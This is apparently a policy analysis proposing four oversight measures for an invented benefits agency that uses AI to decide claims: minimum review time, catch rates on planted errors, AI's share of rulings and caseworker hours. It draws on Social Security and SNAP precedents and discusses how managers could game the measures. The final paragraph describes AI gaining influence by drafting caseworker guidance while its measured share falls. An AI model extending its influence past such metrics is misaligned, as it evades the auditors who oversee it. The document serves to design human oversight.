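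Most of these levels are easy to choose in hindsight. The 15-minute level is an exception because it was already in the agency's guidance. Review time also gives the earliest warning of trouble with oversight and is one of the cheapest measures, as long as the agency counts the rulings that clerks merely confirm. Planted errors cost far more and reveal the trouble a quarter later, but they would also expose reviewers who have plenty of time and don't use it.

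The full re-check measures the harm most directly, but it is the worst at warning of a problem. If the AI is wrong in 3 percent of claims, 400 re-checked rulings should contain two or three uncaught errors in year one and about eight in year three. The chance of finding six or more is only about 25 percent in year two and about 80 percent in year three. Planting errors is more efficient because every planted case contains an error to catch.

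### The four numbers

A sensible set for this agency has one floor, one review trigger and two figures that someone watches without any level attached.

| Figure | Unit and level | Boundary | Who measures it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor: review time | At least 15 minutes of review per AI ruling, averaged over a quarter | Every ruling that AI makes or proposes, whoever signs it, including contractors' work | The agency, from its case system; the state auditor checks the count against the suppliers' invoices | Further claims go to caseworkers until there are enough review hours |
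| Review trigger: planted errors caught | Fewer than 70 of 100 in a quarter | Everyone who reviews AI rulings | The state auditor, who also plants them | The agency's board votes within 30 days on whether AI keeps those claims, and AI takes on nothing new before the vote |
| Monitored: AI's share | Percentage of rulings, separately for awards and refusals | All 400,000 rulings | The state auditor, from 400 files | The auditor publishes it and plants more errors where the share is rising fastest |
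| Monitored: caseworkers' paid hours | Hours a year | Everyone able to decide a claim without AI | The state payroll office | The figure goes into the budget request, so that legislators can fund empty posts |

The floor has a precedent at the US Social Security Administration, where one disability judge disposed of 3,620 cases in fiscal year 2010, or roughly one every 35 minutes of a full working year. According to the Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges from Our February 2012 Report* (2017), managers limited each judge's new assignments to 1,200 a year in fiscal 2012 to stop judges deciding too many cases, and lowered the limit to 760 by 2015.

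At the invented agency, the floor would limit AI to 120,000 rulings a year until the agency found more review time. Raising that to 240,000 would take another 30,000 hours of review, or about 19 people working 1,600 hours each. The agency left 120 posts empty, and filling fewer than a sixth of them would have provided those hours.

That might not bring the catch rate fully back to 80 percent, because reviewers may have lost skill in the meantime. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that "oversight degrades the overseer".

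A poor result on planted errors should lead to a meeting instead of an automatic stop. With 100 planted errors a quarter, reviewers who normally catch 80 percent would catch fewer than 70 less than 1 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a score that low. But the cause could be tired reviewers, a new type of claim or an unusually hard batch of errors, and each needs a different remedy. Similarly, the Social Security Administration never reviews a judge solely because of an unusual approval rate, and looks for at least one other warning sign.

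The two monitored figures have no level because nobody could justify one. Splitting AI's share shows whether AI is moving from awards into refusals, where a mistake can leave a family without food money. Paid hours show how much work people could take back. In year one, 600 people decided 300,000 claims, or 500 each. At that rate, the remaining 480 could decide 240,000 a year, so if the shared model became unavailable, 40 percent of claims would go undecided, even with a second supplier. The agency already knows it depends on one model, so the concentration index would add nothing.

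### How the agency could still cheat

The director's easiest option would be to declare that a proper review takes 7.5 minutes, which would raise capacity to exactly the 240,000 rulings of year three. She could cite *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), which describes a state where experienced caseworkers needed under five minutes to check a case's income figures and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check.

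A shorter review may also be a better one. Chohlas-Wood simulated two ways of finding mistakes before SNAP payments go out. In one, reviewers search the cases that a statistical model rates as risky. In the other, they check specific discrepancies that AI has flagged, starting with the riskiest cases. Relying on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much. The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80 percent of the errors visible in the file and that checking a flag takes five minutes, so it estimates the value of good flags without showing that AI can produce them. No flag would reveal a job the claimant never mentioned. Still, a rigid 15-minute standard could keep the agency from adopting a better method. The auditor should therefore allow a shorter standard, but only after reviewers using it catch at least as many planted errors as before.

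The standard review time may also need to increase. In 2007 the Social Security Administration began expecting its judges to decide 500 to 700 cases a year, but it did not document how it chose that range. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the administration had never formally reviewed the expectation, although case files had grown fivefold on average. The state auditor should time the reviews again every year.

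A manager could also improve the results by discarding bad ones. If reviewers catch 35 of 100 planted errors, and he persuades someone that 50 of the 65 they missed were unfair tests, the score becomes 35 out of 50, or 70 percent, and the board never meets. Something similar happened in SNAP, where states check a sample of their own cases and used to receive bonuses for low error rates. The USDA Office of Inspector General found in 2015 that consultants had taught state reviewers to explain errors away. For example, a reviewer who found a $91 error looked at extra pay slips until it shrank to $74, a step reviewers did not take with cases that looked correct. After seven states hired a consultant, their reported error rates fell by an average of 55 percent. Other causes may have contributed, but the inspectors found no evidence of any that would explain such sudden drops.

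Virginia's agency went further. It admitted telling reviewers to "find a reason to 'drop' the case" if they could not make a decision look correct (Department of Justice, *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*).

Re-reviewing the same files is not a sufficient check. States now review about 50,000 SNAP cases a year and federal staff independently re-review about half, according to GAO's *Improper Payments*. USDA calculates the error rates from both sets of findings. Federal staff were already re-reviewing a sample when the consultants were at work, but the inspectors judged that oversight inadequate. They advised USDA to consider having its own staff or a third party do the reviews instead. At the invented agency, the auditor should keep the list of planted errors and count every one that reviewers miss, whatever the manager thinks of the test. Virginia's reviewers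 had objected to the methods and their manager had threatened to dismiss them, so the invented agency's reviewers also need a way to report pressure directly to the auditor.

The temptation grows with the penalty. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that under a 2025 law, most states whose SNAP error rate reaches 6 percent will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of benefit costs. For a state that pays out $2 billion a year, a rise in the error rate from 5.9 to 6 percent would cost $100 million. Some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the program. To avoid adding to the temptation, none of the invented agency's four numbers carries a fine.

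Reviewers may still learn to recognise planted errors. To find out, the auditor could fully re-check 400 of the AI's rulings every third year. If reviewers seem to catch 80 percent of planted errors but the re-check finds eight wrong rulings instead of two or three, either the planted errors no longer resemble the real ones or the AI has got worse. The re-check averages 1,120 hours a year, and the four numbers take another 1,350. Together they equal about 8 percent of the hours the agency spends on reviewing AI.

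The agency could satisfy all of these checks and still let AI draft the guidance that caseworkers follow. People would then decide more claims, so AI's share of decisions would fall even though it had more influence over who gets benefits. The auditor would notice this only by asking who wrote each change to the guidance and what the alternatives were.
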